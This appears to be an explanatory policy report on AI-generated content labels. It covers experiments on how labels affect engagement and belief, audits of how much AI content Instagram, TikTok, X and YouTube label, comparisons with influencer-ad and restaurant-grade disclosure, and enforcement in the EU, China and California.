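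Other studies found that disclosure did not reduce engagement. In 2025, Gamage and colleagues compared ten label designs that differed in tone, colour and icons, position, and detail. All ten convinced participants that AI had made or edited the content, but none changed engagement, according to Höltervennhoff and colleagues. Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI* describes a study of short videos in which disclosure increased engagement even though it lowered the videos' perceived quality.

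Labels probably reduce engagement a little, and more for personal or emotional posts. Some of the variation may arise because users don't always notice the labels. Wessel cites Meta figures in which only about 0.006% of users engaged with its AI labels. More users than that must have noticed them, since most people who read a label have no reason to tap it, but the figure is still very low.

### Why fewer likes are not a social gain

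The lower engagement in these studies doesn't show that disclosure reduced harm, because the studies averaged over many kinds of AI content, much of which deceives nobody. A fake should do less damage if fewer people share it, but society gains nothing when an AI-illustrated recipe gets 7% fewer likes.

Likes and shares are also poor evidence of belief. A person can believe a fake flood video without liking or sharing it, or share it only to mock it. People who skip a labelled post may also end up watching an unlabelled fake instead. Lower engagement would reduce social losses only if it kept people away from harmful posts in particular, and if seeing those posts would have led them to worse decisions.

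Creators who comply lose engagement, and Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that this could discourage disclosure. Suppose a label reduces a post's engagement by 7%, and a platform catches one in three creators who leave the label off. The platform then adds the label and imposes a penalty on those it catches. Creators would still do better on average by hiding AI use unless the penalty is worth more than 14% of the post's engagement. If the platform catches only one in ten, the penalty has to exceed 63%.

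This calculation applies to an honest creator. Deterring someone who posts fabricated disaster footage would take a much larger penalty, as in the earlier example based on Wu and colleagues' model.

### Labels that only suspect AI

China's rules require platforms to label some posts as suspected AI content. *The paradox of AI content labeling* (Gong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports two online experiments that tested such a label with 760 people in total. Participants watched three short videos in a layout that imitated Bilibili or Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The videos had no label, a clear one ("Content generated by AI") or an ambiguous one ("Suspected AI, please verify"). Participants then rated statements such as "I intend to avoid information from some sources or videos like this".

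In the first experiment, avoidance averaged 3.37 on a seven-point scale without a label, 3.67 with the clear label and 4.05 with the ambiguous one. Only the ambiguous label made a statistically significant difference compared with no label. In the second experiment, avoidance averaged 3.23 without a label and 4.45 with the ambiguous one, a wider gap of 0.88 standard deviations. The clear label again had no significant effect.

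Gong and colleagues attribute the avoidance to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting ideas (here, that a video looks real and that it may not be). But the ambiguous label also told people to verify the video, and a simpler possibility is that they wanted to avoid this chore more than the doubt. Testing "Suspected AI" without the instruction would separate the two explanations. The dissonance measure doesn't settle which is right, because one of its three items measures whether the source or label made the viewer uncomfortable.

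Avoiding a video is useful if it is fake but harmful if it is real footage of an approaching flood, so whether an ambiguous label does good or harm depends on how often the platform's suspicion is right. In the second experiment, avoidance was also higher when the labelling didn't match how the video was made (3.96 against 3.31). A human creator whom a platform wrongly flags could therefore lose viewers both because the video is labelled and because the label is wrong. Some digital artists in China now livestream themselves at work to prove that their art is human-made, according to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*.

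### How creators change their work

Creators may also change what they make when they expect a label. *The Indirect Disclosure Effect* reports two experiments in which people made images with an AI tool. When participants expected the image to carry a disclosure, most left the creative work to the AI because they feared that audiences wouldn't recognise their contribution. Viewers noticed that the AI had contributed more to these images, whether or not they saw a label.

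These experiments seem to conflict with Wu and colleagues' model, which predicts that disclosure pushes creators towards human work. But every participant was working with an AI tool, so the experiments couldn't measure how many creators would have given up AI altogether. Disclosure could plausibly drive some people away from AI and make the rest use it more lazily.

Creators' reduced effort makes sense if the label is the same whether they worked for ten seconds or ten hours. Carney and colleagues found that disclosures signalling more effort reduced the loss of engagement, so labels that recognise human work might also give creators a reason to keep doing it. However, creators would want to claim this recognition, and platforms would struggle to check their claims.

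Artists also seem to care about a platform's general attitude to AI. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* examines two Chinese art platforms. Creators became less active on Lofter after it launched an AI image generator, and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned AI-generated art. Neither policy was a labelling rule, but the results suggest that such a rule could affect how much human work people post, even if viewers ignored the labels.

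### What happened when platforms introduced labels

In *The Impact of AIGC Disclosure Policy on Video Consumption and User Engagement*, Li, Dang and colleagues (2025) used a large video platform's new disclosure policy as a natural experiment. They compared categories in which AI videos were common with categories in which they were rare, before and after the policy began. In their preliminary results, AI videos received fewer plays and likes under the policy.

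Yet labelled AI videos did better than unlabelled ones, whether the creator or the platform had added the label. Li, Dang and colleagues suggest that open disclosure eases viewers' distrust. The difference could equally arise because more skilled creators disclose more often, or because the platform checks popular videos more carefully. Comparing categories before and after the policy doesn't rule out either explanation, and the researchers leave such problems to future work.

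China's September 2025 rule applied to every platform in the country from the same day, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. The evidence so far is mostly enforcement records. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* reports that the social platform Rednote dealt with more than a million cases of AI-related misconduct between January and April 2026, including over 800,000 accounts run by AI and nearly 150,000 AI-generated fake posts. Those numbers could rise because Rednote was catching more fakes or because people were posting more of them. They also don't show whether fewer users lost money or panicked.

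A randomised trial on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, would avoid some of these problems. Deng and Qian (2026), in *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags*, registered a plan to compare five kinds of answer:

- human-written, with no label
- AI-generated, with no label
- labelled "AI-generated"
- labelled as AI-generated and manually revised
- labelled as AI-generated, with references or data

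Deng and Qian planned to run the trial in April 2026, but the registry lists no results. The trial may also be too small. They aimed to detect differences of 0.2 standard deviations with 200 users in each group, but by the usual formula, groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.28 or more. That threshold would be higher after accounting for many users reading the same answers. The main outcomes are clicks, likes, comments, saves and perceived credibility, so even a clear result would provide little evidence about harm.

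Mandatory labelling makes this research harder because researchers can't easily keep an unlabelled control group. They may learn more from changes in how platforms display labels. In May 2026, YouTube announced that it would move its AI labels to just below the video player, and onto the video itself in Shorts. Researchers could compare users who see the more visible labels with the same users a month earlier, although other things on YouTube will have changed in that month too.

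### A label and a $62,000 decision

In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues report a nine-month experiment with 152,634 users of a leading car-sales platform in Asia, where the average car cost about $62,000. Some users saw a summary of the strengths and weaknesses listed in customers' reviews. The label giving the summary's source varied at random.

| Label on the summary | Users | Dealer consultations | Purchases |
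|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21,722 | 1,752 | 70 |
| "Human Editor-Generated" | 21,807 | 1,709 | 97 |
| "AI-Generated" | 22,571 | 2,164 | 38 |

Compared with no label, the AI label raised consultations by nearly a fifth and almost halved purchases. Choi and colleagues think buyers assumed the AI had processed a large number of reviews. In their view, this made the car's strengths convincing enough for buyers to look into it, but its weaknesses worrying enough to stop them buying. If they are right, the label made people trust the summary more, whereas AI labels usually make people trust news less.

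The title calls this backfiring, which it is for a company that sells cars but may not be for buyers. Someone who took a real weakness seriously and kept their $62,000 could have made a better decision, and the experiment counted sales but did not measure whether buyers were later satisfied. When summaries contained only praise, the AI label made almost no difference to purchases (87 with the label, 85 without). Choi and colleagues say the label boosted purchases in that case, but this is true only in comparison with users who saw a balanced AI-labelled summary or no summary.

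The experiment shows that an AI label can change an expensive decision, and that a fall in sales is no easier to interpret than a fall in likes. It doesn't show that labels protect people from fraud, because none of the summaries was an attempt at manipulation.

### Influencers who had to disclose advertising

Rules on influencer advertising are probably the closest precedent for AI labels. They apply on the same platforms, rely on creators to report something about their own posts, and reduce those creators' engagement. Germany introduced disclosure rules for social media in 2016 and in 2017 began fining influencers who broke them, according to the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management.

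Ershov and Mitchell (2021), in *The Effects of Advertising Disclosure Regulations on Social Media*, compared Instagram influencers in Germany with those in Spain. They searched each post for the suggested disclosure terms, and used keywords and machine learning to judge whether the post was sponsored. This let them count undisclosed advertisements.

German influencers started disclosing much more often. But Ershov and Mitchell's published paper (2025) reports that sponsored content also rose by 12%, and that followers saw a larger share of undisclosed advertising than before. Engagement fell, and the paper concludes that followers were probably worse off.

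Disclosure and hidden advertising can both increase if the total number of sponsored posts grows. For example, if influencers disclosed 10 of 100 sponsored posts before the rule and 21 of 112 afterwards, disclosures would more than double, but hidden advertisements would also rise, from 90 to 91. A regulator who counted only disclosures would miss that rise and judge the rule a success.

One possible reason for the increase is that once followers expect influencers to disclose advertising, they take an undisclosed recommendation as sincere, which makes it more valuable to an advertiser. This would be the commercial version of the implied authenticity effect. Ershov and Mitchell's results fit that explanation but don't prove it, since clearer rules might also have led influencers to take on more advertising.

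Self-reporting can fail more completely. In *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?*, Ershov, He and Seiler searched more than 100 million Twitter posts about a large set of brands and found that 96% of influencer posts carried no disclosure. The share fell only slightly over time, despite stronger enforcement. Undisclosed posts tended to come from smaller accounts and to get more engagement per follower than disclosed ones.

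AI labels have one advantage over sponsorship disclosures. A platform may be able to identify an AI-generated picture from the provider's watermark even if the creator doesn't disclose it, whereas a payment leaves no trace in a photograph. But AI labels usually reveal much less than sponsorship disclosures, which show that someone had a paid motive for recommending a product. People do resist persuasion when they learn of such a motive.

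### Hate crime after Germany's removal law

The best evidence that regulating platforms can reduce violence also comes from Germany. Its Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required large social networks to remove clearly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint or risk heavy fines. The networks also had to publish regular reports on complaints and how they handled them.

Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) found in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* that, after the law, anti-refugee hate crimes fell by 1% for every standard deviation of exposure to far-right social media. The effect is small, but it is on actual crimes. Posts also became less hateful, and in an earlier draft Jiménez Durán and colleagues estimated that the toxicity of far-right users' tweets about refugees fell by 4%. People used the moderated platforms more after the law.

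The same law imposed both the removal duty and the reporting duty, so the study can't separate their effects. Removal is the more likely cause, because someone who might attack a refugee hostel is unlikely to have read a half-yearly moderation report but may well have seen fewer posts encouraging an attack. The reports could still have helped indirectly if they made the threat of fines more credible.

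Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, argue that the NetzDG disrupted the channels through which online hatred turns into violence. They acknowledge that removing posts can distort debate, and suggest using language models to soften hateful wording instead. The NetzDG result is evidence for acting on harmful content. Because an AI label leaves the post and its wording unchanged, the result is only very weak evidence for disclosing where content came from.

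The method would apply to AI labels better than the finding would. Platform use varies by place, so after a platform introduced prominent AI labels, researchers could check whether reported fraud fell further in areas where more residents used the platform.

### Restaurant grades and their missing health benefit

For years, the standard example of disclosure that prevented physical harm was the letter-grade hygiene cards that Los Angeles County introduced for restaurant windows in 1998. Jin and Leslie (2003) found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

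The last of these findings did not hold up when Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader re-examined it with more complete data on illness in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before grading was introduced, so illness there was likely to fall afterwards anyway. The same method also showed similar falls in other Southern California counties, which hadn't changed their grading.

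This weakens the finding on inspection scores too. Inspectors knew that a few points could now decide which letter went in the window, and some may have become more generous. The drop in hospital admissions had been good evidence that kitchens really were cleaner. Without it, the best-supported result is that customers paid attention to the grades.

### How AI labels compare

Customers could respond easily to hygiene grades because a grade was a simple signal of quality, someone other than the restaurant had checked it, and customers saw it when choosing where to eat. AI labels only partly match these features.

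| | Hygiene grade | Influencer disclosure | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people learn | How clean the kitchen was | That someone paid for the post | That AI made or altered the content |
| Who checks | A public inspector | Usually nobody before posting | The platform, if a provenance signal survives or a detector works |
| When people see it | Before they sit down | While looking at the post | While looking at the post, or after a click or two |
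| Measured result | Customers responded; no reliable effect on illness | More disclosure, but also more hidden advertising | Usually lower engagement; harm unmeasured |

The biggest difference is that diners can learn from a C grade that the kitchen did badly, but viewers can't learn from an "AI-generated" label whether a flood shown in a post happened. Grades also cover every restaurant, while AI labels don't cover all AI-generated content, so viewers have to guess what a missing label means.

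AI labels could improve most through independent checking. A credential signed by the company whose tool made the file is closer to an outside inspection than to self-disclosure by the person posting it. But that person can avoid the check by posting a screenshot, which doesn't carry the credential.

A label on a post is well placed to affect sharing, since people usually share from the same screen, but not decisions made later and elsewhere, such as whether to leave home before a storm. Warnings are more promising for investment scams. When an advertisement shows a deepfake of a celebrity recommending a fund, the platform controls the button that leads to the payment page. A warning at that button that the celebrity never made the recommendation would have all three features of a hygiene grade. A platform could show the warning to a random half of users and compare how many in each half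 later reported losing money.

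## Audits of how much AI content platforms label

Labels can protect people only from the fakes that carry them. To measure how much AI content platforms label, researchers either collect existing posts and judge which ones AI made, or upload their own AI files and check which ones the platform labels. The 2026 audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues used both methods and found labels on 33% of deepfakes in risk-related searches and 61% of test uploads. The gap suggests that many fakes reach platforms without the signals that would identify them.

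### Where the figure of one third comes from

In late August 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues used fresh accounts to search Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube for 20 keywords. Fifteen related to risks that the Digital Services Act covers, such as "war", "storm" and "politician", and five related to AI, such as "deepfake" and "madewithai". They collected 150 posts per keyword on each platform. After removing duplicates, most posts with several images or videos, and posts from before late August 2023, they had 10,722 posts.

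In the risk-related searches, 19% of Instagram posts carried an AI label, compared with 11% on TikTok, 5% on YouTube and 1% on X. Nobody knows how many of the posts were AI-generated, so these figures don't show what share of AI content each platform labels. X's figure could be low because the platform labels poorly or because its users post less AI content.

To estimate coverage, three of the researchers examined a random sample of 500 posts, 125 from each platform. They counted a post as generated or manipulated only if they saw clear signs, such as impossible physics or a leftover watermark. They then applied the EU's deepfake criteria from the viewpoint of someone with little digital literacy who watches the post once at normal speed.

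At least two people coded each post and settled disagreements by discussion. For most of the sample, their initial judgments of whether a post was a deepfake matched 84% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.68 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). That is respectable for such a difficult judgment, but another team could have identified a somewhat different set of deepfakes.

The 400 posts from risk-related searches included 43 deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) had a label. The audit's abstract calls these labels "platform-applied", but the count includes labels that creators added with the platform's own tool. Because there were only 43 deepfakes, the 95% confidence interval for the labeled share is wide, at about 20% to 47%. The rates for individual platforms are based on even fewer posts.

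There are other reasons why the 33% is not a platform-wide rate. The keywords favoured contentious subjects, and each platform's recommendation system influenced which posts the researchers saw. They collected only short videos from Instagram and YouTube. Platforms may also have removed some fakes before they could appear in a search, and a coverage rate does not count those removals.

The most convincing fakes may be missing from the count, because the researchers counted only posts with clear signs of AI. Five posts they coded as unclear or as showing no signs of AI carried an AI label. The omission could bias the result in either direction. A convincing fake might come from a mainstream tool that attaches a watermark, making it easier for a platform to label, or from someone who carefully removed all such signals.

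The 59 deepfakes with view data had a median of 160,000 views. They came from the whole annotated sample, including the AI-related searches, so the median doesn't show how many people saw the unlabelled ones.

### Test uploads

With test uploads, researchers know that AI made the content. On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues used ten AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They posted all 17 on Instagram, TikTok and X, and also posted the eight videos on YouTube. A day later, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads.

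Fifteen of the 17 files carried machine-readable signals. The other two, made with the tool Luma, had only a visible watermark. Excluding them raises the labeling rate only to 65%, so the platforms did not label about a third of the uploads they could in principle have identified from a signal in the file.

Google's Gemini was the only tool whose files every platform labelled. TikTok says it reads Content Credentials, but it did not label either file from OpenAI, though both had valid credentials. It also labelled a video from Adobe but not an image. YouTube labelled the Luma video even though it had no machine-readable signal, perhaps because of the internal detection system YouTube introduced in May 2026.

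The online publication Indicator had run a similar test in October 2025. It published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. In March 2026, Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram had improved.

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
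|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% |
| X | Not tested | 41% |
| YouTube | About half | 63% |

Instagram's jump from 14% to 82% is surprisingly large. The choice of AI tools doesn't seem to explain it, because in September Instagram labelled all five files from the three companies that Indicator had already tested. Instagram may have fixed a problem, but five files is a very small sample, and Indicator found that the device used for an upload could affect the result. Six of Instagram's 14 labels in September seem to have appeared only in the post description. Without those six, its score would be 47%.

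Some failures occur because platforms check for different signals. Meta's image generator records the use of AI in a metadata field defined by IPTC, a news-industry standards body. According to IPTC, Instagram recognised some of these images in the March test, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. By September, TikTok labelled an image from Meta's tool, but X did not. AI companies' own detectors are also unreliable. When Indicator looked for them in August 2026, seven providers appeared to have no public detection tool, and only one company's tool recognised every test image made by its own AI.

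These tests used only AI-made files, so a platform that labelled every upload would have scored 100%. Measuring wrong labels would require uploading genuine photographs too. The best evidence on wrong labels is the annotated sample. The researchers did not code 323 of its posts as generated or manipulated, and at most five of those (under 2%) had an AI label. Some of the five labels may have been correct. Wrong labels could still become a problem if platforms started guessing more often. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* cites an analysis of TikTok's COVID-19 warnings in which 37.3% of the videos examined had a warning despite containing benign information.

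### Why uploads do better than real posts

Test uploads are close to a best case for detection, because the files come straight from the AI tool. A viral fake has often passed through several accounts and platforms. Platforms strip out most provenance signals, although Rijsbosch and colleagues found that TikTok consistently wrote its own AI labels into the file. A fake saved from Instagram and posted elsewhere may therefore carry much less for the next platform to detect.

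If platforms read every signal perfectly, coverage would rise from 33% to a roughly estimated 50%. This estimate assumes that platforms now label 65% of fakes that arrive with a signal and none of the others, and that creators add no labels. Under those assumptions, about half of fakes arrive with a signal. Creators do add some labels, so the actual share is probably lower. To get well beyond 50%, platforms would have to preserve signals when people save and repost files, or rely more on detectors that judge the content itself.

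Platforms' rules also do not require labels on all AI content. As of August 2026, Instagram required creators to label realistic video and audio but not still images, and X had no general requirement for creators to label AI content. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has called the company's rules for AI deepfakes 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate' (Bell, 2026).

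### Whether coverage is improving

The best earlier study of real posts is AI Forensics' June 2025 audit, *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, by Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues. It examined the top 30 search results for hashtags such as #health, #history and #trump in Germany, Poland and Spain. Two people coded each post without seeing its caption or labels, so a label couldn't influence their judgment of whether AI had made the post.

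On 16 June 2025, 42% of the AI content on TikTok had a label or another disclosure, such as an AI hashtag. Ten days later, 59% did. TikTok probably did not improve that much in ten days, which suggests that these figures can vary a lot by chance. On Instagram, only three of 13 AI posts had a label.

Rijsbosch and colleagues say that labelling rates in their sample are higher than in earlier studies. Overall, 58% of the AI-generated or 3D-rendered posts they identified had a platform label or a visible disclosure in the content. But a fifth of their sample came from searches for terms such as "madewithai", and people who use those terms are probably more willing to disclose. In the risk-related searches, which are closer to AI Forensics' method, the rates ranged from 20% to 50% across the four platforms, no clear improvement on the earlier TikTok rates of 42% and 59%. Counting AI hashtags,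 as AI Forensics did, would hardly raise the rates, because only one caption among the 43 deepfakes mentioned AI.

The evidence is better that who adds the labels has changed. In June 2025, creators had added all but one of the TikTok labels that Stanusch and colleagues found. AI Forensics' *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* (2025) followed 354 largely automated TikTok accounts for a month. Their posts drew 4.5 billion views, and 55% of the AI content had no label. TikTok itself had labelled less than 1.38% of the AI content. By August 2026, creators had added only 37% of the TikTok labels in Rijsbosch and colleagues' full dataset, so TikTok must have added most of the rest.

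Platforms are therefore probably getting better at labelling AI content automatically, as the upload tests also suggest. It is unknown whether they now label a larger share of risky deepfakes, because no earlier audit counted them in the same way. Measuring that change would require repeating the same searches with the same coding rules each year.

Labeling may be far less common in advertising. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports a study of Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands by Resemble AI, a company that sells AI detection. The result calls for caution because the company has an interest in finding undisclosed AI and relied on software to identify AI content. But even if half of the flags were wrong, and both disclosures were among the correct ones, only about 0.1% of the files that used AI would have disclosed it.

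### What platforms report

Platforms could answer much of the question of how much AI content they label by publishing their own figures, but the EU's database of moderation decisions doesn't provide them. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* found about 153 million statements tagged as synthetic media between September 2023 and April 2026. About 130 million reported removals and 19 million reported demotions, while only 1.42 million, or 0.9%, reported labels.

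The database can't show what share of AI content platforms label, so it doesn't establish that they label less than 1%. The main reason is that a platform files no statement when it leaves a post alone, so the total amount of AI content is missing. The tag also describes the content, not the reason for the decision, so a platform may have removed a tagged AI image because it was spam. In addition, the database counts statements rather than individual posts, and only Instagram and X, of the four platforms in the 2026 audit, appear to use the tag.

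The database's count of labels is also incomplete. According to Stanusch and colleagues, TikTok emphasised in a risk assessment that it had labelled more than 4 million AI videos within a year, almost three times the number of labels in the database under this tag for all platforms. TikTok's figure doesn't show what share of AI videos it labelled either. Four million labels would cover 80% of AI videos if users had posted 5 million, but 10% if they had posted 40 million.

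A more useful report would give the results of an independent check of randomly chosen posts, including how many needed a label and how many of those had one. It would also count genuine posts wrongly labelled as AI-generated, so that a platform couldn't improve its score by labelling everything.

### What researchers can see

The DSA's research interfaces omit other data as well as labels. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, tested them by running automated accounts on Instagram and TikTok during two election campaigns. They recorded all the posts the platforms sent to these accounts, over 4,000, and then tried to retrieve the same posts through the interfaces.

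For one Instagram post, the browser received 236 data fields, while the research interface supplied 100. One of the missing fields, "gen_ai_detection_method", presumably records how Instagram identified the content as AI-generated. The platforms don't document these fields, so their meaning is partly guesswork. A researcher using the interface may therefore be unable to tell whether Instagram had flagged a post as AI.

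Bekavac and Mayer could also retrieve only about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. Meta has since lowered the number of followers an account needs before researchers get full access to its posts from 25,000 to 100, which would exclude only about 2.5% of the Instagram posts in the study. This improves access to posts but doesn't restore the missing label fields.

Deleted posts are harder to recover. When Bekavac and Mayer last checked their TikTok sample, 54% of the political posts were still online, compared with 79% of the others. Both platforms require researchers to delete their copies of posts that are no longer online. An auditor who starts a few weeks after an election will therefore miss many of the most important posts.

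The alternative is to collect posts directly from the website or app, as Rijsbosch and colleagues did. But Meta's and TikTok's research terms prohibit this kind of scraping, so researchers who audit labels independently may come into conflict with the company they depend on for other data. On X and YouTube, scraping also couldn't reliably show whether the platform or the creator had added a label.

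### What one-third coverage does to belief

Because of the implied authenticity effect, the overall change in belief depends on coverage. The effect sizes in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* were about −0.27 standard deviations for labelled AI images and a fifth as much in the other direction, or +0.054, for unlabelled images. If c is coverage, the average change in belief across all fakes is:

Change = c × (−0.27) + (1 − c) × 0.054

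| Coverage | Average change in belief (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 10% | +0.02 |
| 17% | 0 |
| 20% | −0.01 |
| 33% | −0.05 |
| 47% | −0.10 |
| 100% | −0.27 |

At 33% coverage, labels reduce belief in fakes by about a fifth as much as they would at full coverage. If half of viewers would otherwise believe a typical fake, a fall in belief of 0.05 standard deviations reduces that share to about 48%. Below about 17% coverage, labels increase average belief in fakes. The confidence interval for coverage is 20% to 47%, so the benefit could be anywhere from almost zero to twice the central estimate.

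The calculation assumes that effects from a survey of German Instagram users apply to people scrolling through four platforms. Many of those people won't notice a label. Across Rijsbosch and colleagues' full dataset, only 60% of Instagram's AI labels were directly visible. If the same were true of labels on deepfakes, and hidden labels had no effect, effective coverage would fall from 33% to about 20%, and the benefit would almost disappear.

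The break-even calculation also assumes that belief rises as much for unlabelled fakes as for unlabelled images in general. The experiment's estimate for fakes alone is smaller and less certain, at about 0.033 standard deviations, and using it lowers the break-even point to 11%.

The most doubtful assumption is that the rise is the same at every level of coverage. This can't be true when coverage is near zero, because labels that nobody sees can't make other posts look authentic. In the experiment, half of the AI images had labels. If the rise were proportional to coverage, labels would reduce average belief in fakes at every level, and there would be no break-even point. The 17% figure is therefore better read as a warning about low coverage than as a target for regulators.

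The formula gives every fake equal weight, although some reach far more people. The deepfakes with view data averaged 8 million views, 50 times the median, so a few must have drawn most of the audience. Suppose 14 of the 43 deepfakes were labelled, and that one of the 43 had 50 million views while the rest had 160,000 each. Coverage measured by views would be 92% if the most-viewed fake were labelled and 4% if it were not. Platforms already have the view counts to measure coverage this way, and they could reduce exposure to unlabelled fakes with the least effort by checking posts that are starting to spread.

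## Enforcement, evasion and compliance costs

Platforms have more reason to label more than a third of risky deepfakes if they face penalties for missing the rest. By early December 2026, no regulator in the EU or California appeared to have fined a company over a missing AI label, while China had penalised thousands of accounts and three apps. Tougher enforcement would probably get platforms to label more AI-generated content. But it would have the least effect on people who deliberately remove the marks, and it could lead platforms to wrongly label more genuine content as AI-generated. Official cost estimates leave out nearly everything platforms spend on labelling.

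### Who can punish a missing label

| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Action so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | National market surveillance authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | No fine known |
| EU Digital Services Act | European Commission, for the largest platforms | 6% of worldwide turnover | €120 million fine on X, not about AI labels |
| China's labelling measures | Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies | Set by other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law | Campaigns against accounts, posts and apps |
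| California AI Transparency Act | Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel | $5,000 per violation, with each day a separate violation | No case known; platform duties start in January 2027 |

*AI Regulation Brings €15M Fines for Opaque Chatbots* (Chen, 2026) reports the maximum fine under the AI Act. The Act sets the limit at €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small or medium-sized one. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks a fine of at most €60,000.

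An authority can check a provider fairly easily by generating a few files and looking for the marks. The EU's code of practice should help, because it expects providers to give authorities, researchers and news organisations a way to verify whether AI made a file, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026). Deployers are harder to check. The authority has to find an unlabelled deepfake, identify who posted it and show that this person wasn't acting privately. Even then, legal scholars cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues think a breach of the AI Act's disclosure duty is unlikely to oblige a platform to remove the post.

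California's penalty is small for a big company. If a court counts each day as one violation, a platform that ignored one duty for a year would owe about $1.8 million. Counting each unlabelled file as a violation would produce a far larger sum, but the text of SB 1000 (CalMatters, 2026) doesn't clearly allow it. The bill, which became law on 30 September 2026, also extended the act to providers of every size and removed their duty to offer users a visible label.

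The EU and California mainly penalize companies and largely leave platforms to punish ordinary creators who hide their use of AI. In Wu and colleagues' model, a platform may choose a penalty too low to deter determined fakers.

### The decision against X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first non-compliance decision under the DSA, as Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, explains. The decision concerned three duties, and PPC Land's *European Commission fines X €120 million for transparency violations* gives the article numbers:

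- Article 25(1) bans deceptive design. Anyone could pay X for a blue tick and "verified" status without a meaningful check of who they were, which exposed users to impersonation scams.
- Article 39 requires a public archive of advertisements. X's archive was unreliable and not transparent enough for outsiders to investigate possible threats.
- Article 40(12) requires platforms to give researchers access to public data, which X had failed to do.

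None of the three breaches for which the European Commission fined X concerned AI labels. X had 60 working days to tell the Commission what it would do about its blue tick and 90 to address the other two breaches, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

The decision still matters for labelling because auditors need platforms' data to measure coverage, and the Commission has now fined a company for obstructing researchers. The blue tick also resembles a provenance notice, since both suggest that somebody has checked the account or post. A platform that put a "captured with a camera" notice on posts without good evidence might face a similar complaint about deceptive design, although nobody seems to have tested that argument.

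### China's campaigns

In February 2026, Chinese regulators announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content (TechNode, *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content*, 2026). The violations included invented stories and impersonations of public figures, so many of the accounts were probably penalised as much for deception as for the missing label.

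This suggests that labelling duties could be useful even if labels have no effect on viewers. An official could punish someone for a missing label by showing that AI made the content, without having to establish what really happened, as punishing a false story would require. A government could also use this power against unlabelled AI content that is true but unwelcome.

Two months later the regulator found that three AI tools, CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI, had broken the labelling rules, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026). Its measures included regulatory interviews, orders to fix the problem and warnings. It also penalised the individuals responsible, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026), but neither report mentions a fine.

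The largest enforcement totals come from a Chinese campaign that began in April 2026. In the first phase, regulators removed more than 6 million items and acted against 26,000 accounts and 14,000 AI products. In the second, they removed 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts (Hong Kong China News Agency, *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個*, 2026). These totals don't show how many items lacked a label, because the campaign also covered violent and vulgar content, harm to children (Xinhua, *China cracks down on AI misuse*, 2026), and low-grade AI content that officials call "digital swill" (Xinhua, *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production*, 2026).

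The totals also don't show whether deception fell. Xinhua reports that China produced more than 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips in 2025. The 543,000 items from the February campaign would be less than 0.03% of that, even if all of them were clips. The comparison suggests that regulators can't police posts one at a time, and that most of the pressure on creators has to come through platforms. It doesn't show how many offenders escaped, because most of the 2 billion clips were presumably harmless.

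### How many people are checking

Enforcement in Europe and California depends on few officials. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) expected each EU country to need the equivalent of one to 25 full-time staff to supervise the AI Act. That is 27 to 675 people across the 27 countries, for the entire act and not just its labelling rules. A country at the low end would have one official to supervise companies the size of Google. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* describes a later Commission proposal to strengthen the EU's central AI Office, which could take over some of the work from national staff.

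California's Justice Department asked for two deputy attorneys general, an analyst and a legal secretary to enforce AB 853, which added duties for platforms and camera makers. It put the cost at about $1 million or less and said it could not absorb this in its existing budget (California Senate Appropriations Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025)). A separate bill on an AI programme for the Attorney General stalled in committee in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB69* (2025).

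SB 1000 then extended the law to small providers, yet the same department expected no significant extra cost (California Senate Appropriations Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026)). The department probably expects to wait for complaints, since inspecting the newly covered companies would likely add significant cost.

Companies have also volunteered little information about their compliance. The day after California's transparency law took effect, a reporter asked Meta and Google whether they were complying, and neither responded (Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026)).

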